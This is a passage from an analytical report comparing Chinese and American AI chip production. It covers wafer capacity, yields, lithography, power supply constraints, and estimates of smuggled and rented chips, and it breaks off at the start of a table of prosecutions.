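Estimates of China's capacity differ more than estimates of its yield. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and called that estimate conservative. But in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output at under 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports these figures alongside the bank UBS's estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027.

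The three estimates count different things. SemiAnalysis counts capacity at 7 nm and below, while UBS seems to include the much older 22 and 28 nm processes, so its figure for 7 nm alone would be a good deal lower. Nikkei's number is for 7 and 5 nm chips, and may be closer to the number of wafers factories start than to their full capacity. Some of SMIC's machines are idle. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, told investors that the company had bought key equipment early but couldn't yet get the machines that go with it, so some of it might not form production lines in 2026. SMIC and Huawei don't publish figures for advanced wafers, so everyone else has to infer them from equipment sales and conversations with suppliers.

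Estimates also depend on which factories an analyst includes. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, now has a 7 nm line. Reuters' sources expected it to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei reportedly helped set it up, and the chip designer Biren plans to use it. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

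Huawei's own plants are harder to judge. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reporting that plants it believes Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. That doesn't seem to have happened. In February, Huawei-linked firms were still building pilot lines, and in August, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic.

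A rough calculation shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Assume that every advanced wafer goes to the Ascend 950, that die yield is 35%, that 75% of packages survive, and that memory is unlimited:

| Advanced wafers a month | Ascend 950s a year | H100e a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 (Nikkei's upper figure for early 2026) | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 60,000 (SemiAnalysis, 2026) | 14 million | 7 million |
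| 80,000 (SemiAnalysis, 2027) | 18 million | 9 million |
| 100,000 (reported target) | 23 million | 11 million |
| 600,000 (reported target for 2030) | 136 million | 68 million |

That is 19 finished chips per wafer, close to the 18 implied by McGuire's estimate of what Huawei would need to match Nvidia. Even if SMIC gave Huawei all its advanced wafers in 2027, Huawei would produce well under half of Nvidia's 2026 output of about 23 million H100e. Only the 2030 target in the table would change this, and it would need a thirtyfold expansion. For comparison, TSMC's capacity for its newest 2 nm process alone is heading for 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

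By the same arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei more than logic does, though by a much smaller margin on Nikkei's figure for SMIC than on SemiAnalysis'. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects this year need about 4,700 wafers a month. That is 8% of SemiAnalysis' figure but about a quarter of Nikkei's, and phone chips and every other AI chip designer compete for the rest.

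Smaller designers may well run out of wafers first. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce names Cambricon as one company that limited capacity could hold back, and adds that SMIC's older N+2 process still has the best yield of its advanced processes. VnEconomy reports that the state will coordinate the allocation of new output, with Huawei getting the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Moore Threads. China as a whole could therefore be short of wafers while its largest chip company is short of memory.

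### Transistor density to 2030

Nvidia's Rubin chip uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, as TSMC moves to a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029.

SMIC can still make some progress without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. This would require SMIC to squeeze the rows of transistors closer together and probably use quadruple patterning on two more layers. They think each change is plausible alone, but expect the two together to take longer and cost more than the last step did. The process after that, N+5, could reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, a new and difficult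 technique that needs very precise thinning and alignment.

These gains are small next to what Huawei has promised. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, should have four times the arithmetic speed of the 950, but N+4 would increase density by only about 20%. Without faster clocks or a better design, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950, or about seven dies of the present size. Each chip would be much faster, but each wafer would yield hardly any more computing power. A package with that many dies would also have more ways to fail, and each failure would waste more good silicon.

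### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past this with LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuitry across two layers and joins them face to face by hybrid bonding. This method fuses tiny copper pads without solder, and the pads can sit so close together that the joint works almost like another layer of wiring. A signal can then travel a short distance between the layers instead of a long way across the die.

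Huawei's first folded chip is the 2026 Kirin for its Mate 90 phones. The company reports 54% more transistors in the same footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The chip can't achieve the power saving and the speed gain at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed from 2.75 to 2.5 gigahertz and running at a lower voltage, and the speed gain at full voltage. It folded only the most critical parts of the chip.

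Huawei's density figures also need adjusting before they can be compared with other chipmakers'. Huawei counts 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its Kirin line in 2025 and projects 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, the year of its 1.4-nanometre target. Ahmad and Wagner convert the last two figures to the standard measure and get 215 and 295 million. Huawei also counts the transistors in two or more stacked layers but divides by the area of only one. By that method, AMD's MI450X, which also stacks logic, would have 460 million in 2026. The transistors in Huawei's stack would still be 5 to 7 nm-class devices, with the power consumption of that class.

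Phone chips are a much easier place to start than the Ascend, which won't use LogicFolding until 2030. A phone processor produces perhaps 10 watts of heat and an Ascend produces hundreds, some of which has to escape through the other layer. Yield is also worse for large dies. If the factory bonds whole wafers without choosing the good dies first, a stack works only when both dies do:

exp(−D × A) × exp(−D × A) = exp(−D × 2A)

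A stack of two dies therefore has the same yield as one die of twice the area. At the defect density used above, half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 12% of stacks made from 400 mm² dies would, and under 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but not the losses from failed bonding.

LogicFolding doesn't save many wafers either, since two layers use about twice as much silicon as one. It helps Huawei most if the weakness of each chip is the main constraint, as Epoch AI expects by the end of the decade, and much less if wafers are scarce.

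China can at least buy most of the machines. Epoch found that US controls don't cover the tools that align and bond wafers, cut them into dies or inspect the joints. They do cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with copper, and partly cover those that etch them. Huawei will need these restricted tools most when it tries to improve yield or go beyond two layers. Sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, suggest that Chinese firms may be preparing for this. China's share of those sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. The memory maker YMTC already uses the technique for flash memory, which runs cooler and tolerates more defects than AI chips do.

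### China's own lithography machines

Nearly all the wafers in these estimates depend on ASML's machines. Its NXT:1980 machines, which it can still sell to China and even to some SMIC sites, can make 7 nm-class chips. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times report. SemiAnalysis says Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls about six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders.

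A stock of machines still needs maintenance. The October 2022 rule barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, so American toolmakers withdrew service engineers from some plants. Zhao's complaint about missing equipment suggests another weakness. A production line needs every type of machine, so if China can't get one type, the others will sit idle.

China is now making its own DUV machines. SMIC began testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup, in September 2025, according to *Semiconductors*, a background page by the German research institute MERICS. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had started producing immersion machines, the type that uses water, for limited commercial deployment. UDN reports that SMIC has used Yuliangsheng's 28 nm-class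 machine with multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips, but that Chinese machines may need years of testing and adjustment to match ASML's productivity. Multi-patterning makes low productivity a bigger problem, because a slow machine loses time on every extra exposure.

The lenses are an even bigger problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that the leading Chinese machine uses optics that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. People in the industry think the optics came from China's second-hand market, which couldn't supply a large production run. Huawei has invested in Chinese companies that are developing replacements for the lenses and the light source. Even with those replacements, the factories would need foreign chemicals, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines use (James,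 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

China is stronger in chipmaking equipment other than advanced lithography machines. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that the domestic share of China's equipment market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and that it is now 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Multi-patterning relies heavily on both, though most of these sales were probably to factories making older chips. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) also mass-produces simpler lithography machines without the water layer. These can't print a 7 nm chip's finest layers, but they should easily be able to print its top layers of wiring, which have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres.

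CSIS also reports that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype EUV machine. The team reportedly includes former ASML engineers, who used parts from older ASML machines. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology in volume until 2019. China should need less time, because it knows that the design works and has people who have built such a machine. But it would also have to reproduce a supply chain that doesn't exist in China, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese advanced lithography machines to make a difference before 2030.

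### Whether engineers are the limit

China has made much of its progress by hiring people who had already done the work elsewhere. Liang Mong Song was a senior research director at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before becoming SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. CXMT's foreign recruits included engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to SemiAnalysis, and American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the manufacturing process. The reported EUV team is another example. This experience is hard to replace because much of what process engineers know about tracing a defect to one of several hundred steps isn't written down.

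A shortage of engineers doesn't seem to limit China's output today. If it did, we would expect reports of machines standing idle for lack of people to run them, but Zhao blamed idle machines on missing equipment. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and Huawei is short of memory, so an extra thousand engineers wouldn't give either company many more chips this month.

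Engineers do affect how quickly the other limits ease. Raising the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 50% would give Huawei 43% more dies from the same wafers, and whether that takes one year or three depends heavily on which engineers work on it. The same is true of copying a lens or starting up a new factory. Beijing seems to understand this, since it made SMIC share its process with Hua Hong. Talent may come closest to limiting output directly at Huawei's new plants, because they need whole crews at once and Huawei, SMIC and Hua Hong all want the same experienced people.

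The United States has also been short of skilled workers. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year, to 2025, because it couldn't find enough of them to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory has since gone into production. The shortage slowed the move of chipmaking to the United States but had little effect on Nvidia's output, because TSMC was making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

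AI researchers matter in a different way, because they affect how much work each chip does. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could help Huawei as American labs have helped Nvidia, by running demanding workloads on its chips and reporting what breaks. Chinese labs have good reason to help because they are short of computing power, and they may be more willing than American companies to share details of their models. Improving the chips this way also takes time, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips showed.

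AI design tools could reduce the need for some of these engineers, especially chip designers. US sanctions keep Huawei from using the leading American design software. The Chinese software it uses instead is good enough to produce phone processors that ship, but it seems to limit what designers can do. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of basic circuit cell in Huawei's Kirin processor, while designers using TSMC's N6 process can choose between a compact type and a faster one. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for laying out folded chips, and Hart reports that Chinese firms are starting to use AI in chip design.

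Process engineers would gain less from AI. It can search measurements for the cause of a defect, and may do so better than a person, but the factory still has to run new wafers through hundreds of steps to find out whether a fix works, which takes months. Huawei's phone chips may help more than any software, because tens of millions of phones a year give its factories many more stacked dies to learn from than Ascend production would.

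## Whether electricity limits the United States before chips limit China

China is short of AI chips but has electricity to spare. American companies have far more chips but are struggling to find enough power for them. If the power shortage became severe enough, the American lead in chips would stop mattering. Converting a year's output of chips into the gigawatts needed to run them gives a fair idea of how severe the shortage would have to be.

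### Generation, connection and equipment

A "power shortage" can mean too few power plants, long waits to connect new plants and data centers to the grid, or too little of the equipment needed to build them.

A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce, which can overstate the power available because solar panels, for example, produce nothing at night. Grid planners therefore use effective capacity, the output they can count on when demand peaks. CSIS lists the shares of nameplate capacity that PJM, the largest American grid, counts as effective: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. American nameplate capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts. But wind and solar have been replacing coal, so effective capacity has stayed flat and may even have fallen.

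Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* blames delays in connecting to the grid instead. Before a power plant or data center can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change power flows and whether the grid needs upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The American Public Power Association, summarising a July 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that going from request to operation now takes more than five years. Developers are waiting to connect 2,061 gigawatts of plants and storage, over one and a half times the capacity on the grid today. Most of it will never be built, since only 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 had come online by the end of 2025.

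These two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to. Effective capacity matters most during the few hours when demand peaks. A data center that can slow down or run its own generators in those hours puts much less strain on the grid, and Works in Progress complains that connection rules give little credit for this. Shortages lie ahead either way. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a power shortfall in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM couldn't buy as much future capacity as it expected to need.

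Equipment may be the hardest of the three to fix quickly. Every large site needs high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, the wait for a transformer was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now four or five years. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, reports that waits of more than five years are common for large gas turbines. Horton, a former British energy official, says manufacturers are reluctant to build more factories because they expanded in the last American power boom, around 2000, and then demand collapsed. By 2005 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB was closing transformer plants and cutting a tenth of the jobs in that business.

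China is the world's largest producer of transformers, switchgear and substations, so the United States partly depends on Chinese equipment to relieve its power shortage. China could make that shortage worse by restricting exports, although this would hurt its own manufacturers.

### Regulators and the Texas freeze

The federal government wants data centers connected to the grid faster. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large customers, aiming to have requests for power handled within 90 days. In return, data centers may have to bring their own power or cut their use when the grid is under stress, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. But when the grid operator PJM proposed a plan for curtailing large customers that don't bring matching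 new generation, FERC rejected most of it in October. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

Texas had been the easy place to build data centers, and CSIS expected it and Virginia to hold about a third of American capacity in 2030. Then, on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to join the grid. ERCOT paused its first group study of large customers and stopped giving data centers of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On September 21, Abbott directed the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits until the audit was complete. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) adds that Abbott wants data centers to pay for all the electric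 infrastructure they need. The same regulator issues air permits for gas turbines, the usual way around a grid delay, so the September order blocked that option too.

The permit halt lasted eight weeks. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but there was no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's pause is more serious because a permit to build is no use without power.

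Most of the demand in Texas's queue for grid connections is speculative. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 gigawatts, in a state where demand has never gone much above 90. In September ERCOT, the grid operator, placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier, which is still more than two thirds of the state's record peak demand.

### How much power AI uses

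The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, and the agency's November 2026 outlook raises this slightly, to 1,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA puts data center capacity at 120 gigawatts today and expects another 120 by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI.

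The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, and would reach about 50 if companies finished them all. That is fast growth for an industry said to be short of power. The agency says its projection would have been higher without bottlenecks, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes it as naming advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment. Two of these three are chip shortages. If American companies had large stocks of chips they couldn't power, they probably wouldn't still be competing so hard for memory to make more.

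Estimates for the United States alone are less consistent. Horton cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. The starting figure looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and American companies owned most of the chips. They have put some of those chips in other countries, but surely not enough to leave only 5 gigawatts in the United States. In a document urging the government to make power easier to get, Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, two years sooner than the projection Horton cites.

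Companies planned to open 12 gigawatts of data center campuses in the United States in 2026, but construction is behind schedule. Horton cites an April Bloomberg report that only a third of this capacity was under construction, and NYU DRI says nearly half faced delay or cancellation.

### Gas turbines on site

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity, usually from gas. American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*, which reports on the IEA's November outlook. Few will be running soon. Earlier in the year, the IEA estimated that on-site gas might power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the on-site projects.

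Reliable on-site power also requires extra capacity, which the IEA calculates at 30% to 70% more than the data center uses. An isolated site needs spare turbines because it can't draw on the grid when one fails. AI workloads add to the need because a site's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries help with these swings, and data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

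The main difficulty with on-site gas is getting the turbines, as the extra ones don't cost much compared with the data center they power. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1-gigawatt data center at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to power it. If that estimate doesn't already include spare capacity, adding 30% to 70% would cost another $1 billion to $2.5 billion, or 3% to 7% of the total. Turbine prices have probably risen since then, as orders jumped by 70% in 2025.

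### What China adds each year

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst cited in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of the new capacity, and coal and gas accounted for 54 gigawatts.

PJM's factors give a rough idea of how much of that China can rely on. Counting all the wind and solar as solar puts the year's additions at about 90 gigawatts of effective capacity, and counting it all as wind puts them at about 165. Most of it was solar, so the figure is in the lower half of that range. The factors come from an American grid with different weather and demand, but the adjustment is clearly large.

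Counting only effective capacity shrinks the American figure even more. By the same comparison, the United States added about 43 gigawatts in 2024. CSIS reports that 30 of these were solar and 5 were wind, which together are worth less than 6 gigawatts of effective capacity. Even if the remaining 8 counted in full, the total would be under 14. China still added between 6 and 12 times as much effective capacity as the United States.

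Most of China's new power will go to factories, homes and vehicles, so the total additions are less relevant here than Rhodium's forecast of what will be left over, which is enough for 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China and had just toured the country's AI centers, as saying that people there treat energy as a "solved problem". The IEA expects coal to supply about half of Chinese data centers' electricity by the end of the decade.

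### A year of chips in gigawatts

Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip and Nvidia's Blackwell rack about 2, including each chip's share of the processors and networking around it. A data center also needs power for cooling, storage and conversion losses. Epoch AI finds that AI chips account for about 40% of a site's power, so adding 50% to the rack power to cover everything outside the racks seems reasonable.

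| | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Power for the racks | 2.2 GW | 12 GW |
| Power for the whole site | 3.3 GW | 18 GW |
| Home country's new nameplate capacity (2024) | 429 GW | about 43 GW |
| Share of that capacity the chips would need | 0.8% | 41% |
| Home country's new effective capacity (2024) | 90–165 GW | under 14 GW |
| Share of that capacity the chips would need | 2–4% | over 100% |

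The power figures are for last year's systems and will differ for Huawei's and Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia also sells chips worldwide, so the American grid doesn't have to supply all 18 gigawatts. But the table shows why the two sides complain about different things. Powering a year's output of Nvidia chips would take more than all the dependable capacity the United States added in 2024, while a year's output of Huawei chips would take a few percent of what China added. At that rate, Huawei would need more than 80 years to use up the spare power Rhodium forecasts for 2030.

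More electricity would therefore do nothing for Huawei's output today.

### How many American chips would have to stand idle

If Nvidia produces R times as much computing power as Huawei, the two are level when only 1/R of Nvidia's new chips are running. The share standing idle would be

idle share = 1 − 1/R

With a 25-fold gap, 96% of American computing power (1 − 1/25) would have to sit idle before China drew level. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, a 17-fold gap, the share is 94%. If smugglers diverted 4% of American output to China, the Institute for Progress' ratio of 11 would still require 91%. The share of chips sitting idle would be higher than these figures, because companies would switch on their best chips first.

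Running 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output takes about 0.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at full load. For China to catch up this year through American power shortages alone, the electricity available for all of Nvidia's new chips worldwide would have to be less than that one campus needs.

A smaller power shortage would still shrink the lead. One-third of the planned American campus capacity, 4 gigawatts, was under construction in April. If companies could power only that many gigawatts of new Nvidia chips this year, about 22% of Nvidia's output would run, and the gap in new working computing power would fall from 26 times to about 6 times. That is a big loss, but most of the idle chips would start running when the power arrived, though they would be a year or two older by then.

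### Why scarce power makes good chips worth more

When electricity is scarce, the measure of a chip that matters is its computing power per megawatt. If Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much per megawatt as Blackwell, as Nvidia claims, a 100-megawatt site filled with Rubins could do the work of a 540-megawatt Blackwell site. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power as Blackwell for the same peak arithmetic, so matching the Rubin site would take about 1,240 megawatts of CloudMatrix systems. China might well have that much power, but it would also need enough chips to use it.

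Nvidia's 5.4-fold figure is somewhat doubtful. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, and at that pace a 5.4-fold gain takes five years. A Rubin chip's peak 4-bit arithmetic is only about 2.6 times that of Nvidia's B300, the best Blackwell, so unless Rubin draws less power, its peak arithmetic per watt can't have improved by more than that. Nvidia presumably measured how fast whole systems serve a particular model, which also reflects better memory, networking and software. Customers care about that speed, but the gain depends heavily on the model. It is safer to assume that a new generation does between 2.6 and 5.4 times as much work per megawatt.

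Even the low figure raises the price a company should be willing to pay for Rubins. By Asterisk's prices, the building and the gas plant for a 1-gigawatt site cost $13.5 billion, whichever chips go inside. Filling the site with Blackwells costs another $20 billion. The company would need 2.6 Blackwell sites to match the computing of one Rubin site, at a total cost of about $87 billion. It could therefore pay up to $74 billion for enough Rubins to fill one site and be no worse off. If it couldn't get the other 1.6 gigawatts at any price, it might pay even more.

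The electricity argument is partly self-defeating, because the scarcer power is in the United States, the more American companies gain from having the most efficient chips, which China can't make. A Chinese company with cheap power and few chips gains much less from efficiency.

Old sites can't always take new chips, though. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. By then, one rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. A building designed for lower-power racks may need new cooling, new wiring and stronger floors before it can hold the new ones.

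### If American installations stalled for years

One year of power shortages wouldn't cost the United States its lead, but several might. If American companies could switch on only 4 gigawatts of new AI chips each year from now on, they could add about 5.2 million H100e a year, assuming Nvidia's 2026 mix of chips. The table compares that figure with Huawei's output, using Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028 and its very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030.

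| New computing power per year (million H100e) | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US at 4 GW a year, chips no more efficient | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| US at 4 GW a year, chips 40% more efficient each year | 5.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Huawei | 0.9 | about 1 (Chinese memory only) | 12–18 |

If American installations stayed stuck at 4 gigawatts, China's surplus electricity would start to matter in about 2030. Before about 2029, China would have too few chips for the extra power to make a difference. If American chips also stopped improving, Huawei would pass the United States in late 2029. If they kept improving at the usual rate, Huawei alone would still be slightly behind in 2030, but other Chinese chip designers could close the gap by adding as much as half of Huawei's total.

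This scenario requires China's memory makers to expand far faster than most analysts expect and the American stall to last four years. The second condition looks unlikely at present. According to NYU DRI, American spending on data center construction in the first months of 2026 was nearly four times its pace a year earlier. Horton's projection implies 9 new gigawatts a year. At that rate and with the same efficiency gains, the United States would add about 45 million H100e in 2030, still 2.5 to 4 times Huawei's output in the optimistic case.

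The comparison also covers only new chips. If China drew level in 2030, it would still be well behind in total computing power for a while, though the older American chips would matter less each year.

### A cost and a delay, or a ceiling

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and the prices above make this plausible. The gas plant accounts for about a tenth of the total cost of a 1-gigawatt data center, including chips and power. If the plant cost twice as much, the whole project would cost about 10% more, and a company spending $20 billion on chips wouldn't cancel over that.

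Waiting for electricity costs companies much more than the electricity itself. If chips last five years, $20 billion worth of them lose about $4 billion in value for every year they sit idle, which is more than the price of the gas plant. Companies should therefore be willing to pay for almost any source of power that arrives sooner, including rented generators, batteries, or a power plant they abandon once the grid connection is ready. This fits how they behave, and it suggests that much of the shortage will turn into higher costs.

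Companies can also split a training run between places that each have some spare power. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Companies can build abroad too, and developers plan 11 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers in Canada. But the IEA finds that planned data centers in Denmark and Finland far exceed what those grids can support, as they do in Texas and Northern Virginia. The Gulf has plenty of energy, but Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment there, and the IEA notes that data centers in conflict zones have already come under attack.

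Horton replies to the cost argument that spending more can't overcome the shortage of transformers. Some in the energy industry propose powering data centers with private networks of solar panels and batteries, which manufacturers can supply in months. Horton accepts that this could work for a 100-megawatt data center, but says that a site of a gigawatt or more would still need high-voltage transformers made to order. A company that orders one today might get it in 2031. Paying more would get it sooner by making another buyer wait longer, without increasing the country's total supply, which can't grow until the factories expand.

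Politics can also impose limits that companies can't pay to remove. New York state has imposed a moratorium on new data centers. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium for sites above 20 megawatts. ERCOT's pause stopped the companies in the Texas queue even though they could have afforded almost any connection fee.

The cost argument is stronger for the next few years, because companies can still find generators to rent and sites with some spare capacity, and they are also short of memory and packaging. The ceiling argument gets stronger as AI needs more power. If American AI grew from 50 gigawatts in 2030 to 500 in 2035, as Horton calculates from the present growth rate, it would need more electricity than all American customers buy today. Turbines and transformers take five years to arrive, so companies would have to order the first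 of them about now, before they know whether anyone will want the computing power.

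## Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers don't depend only on what SMIC and CXMT can make. They also use American chips that smugglers bring into China, that data centers abroad rent out, or that Nvidia and AMD sell under licence. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China had from each source at around the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% range | Share of total |
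| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

Without foreign chips, China would have had about a third as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. This supports ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, which exclude rented chips and come to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total.

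### How much smugglers have brought in

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers add up what investigators and journalists have found and estimate how much went undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this for both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

One Epoch estimate starts from allegations by prosecutors and reporters that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, went missing from legal supply chains in 2024 and 2025. Epoch discounts this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then assumes that about 25% of smuggling is discovered, a rate based partly on tax evasion, and arrives at 530,000 H100e. A second estimate starts from sales in China. Epoch multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by what each might sell in a year and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports,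 which gives 700,000 H100e.

Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The export-side estimate would rise to about 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling were detected, and fall to about 170,000 if 80% were.

Other published estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 to get its 452,000 H100e. Epoch's chip count is only about a quarter higher than ChinaTalk's, but Epoch assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, which are worth about 2.5 H100e each. The three estimates aren't independent,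 since Epoch also reused part of the CNAS model.

SemiAnalysis has a larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of the bare chip. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers, each Blackwell would account for about 3 kilowatts, and the total would be 500,000 chips or 1.25 million H100e, near the top of Epoch's range.

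Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson says that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of its controlled products. Half a percent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 100,000, about a third of the total from public allegations. Nvidia is right that the share is small, since even Epoch's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's stock. That amount is large only relative to China's own total.

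Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, that money would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling routes.

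### The prosecutions

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. These are the largest, along with one from Taiwan:

| Case | Authorities acted | Alleged scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
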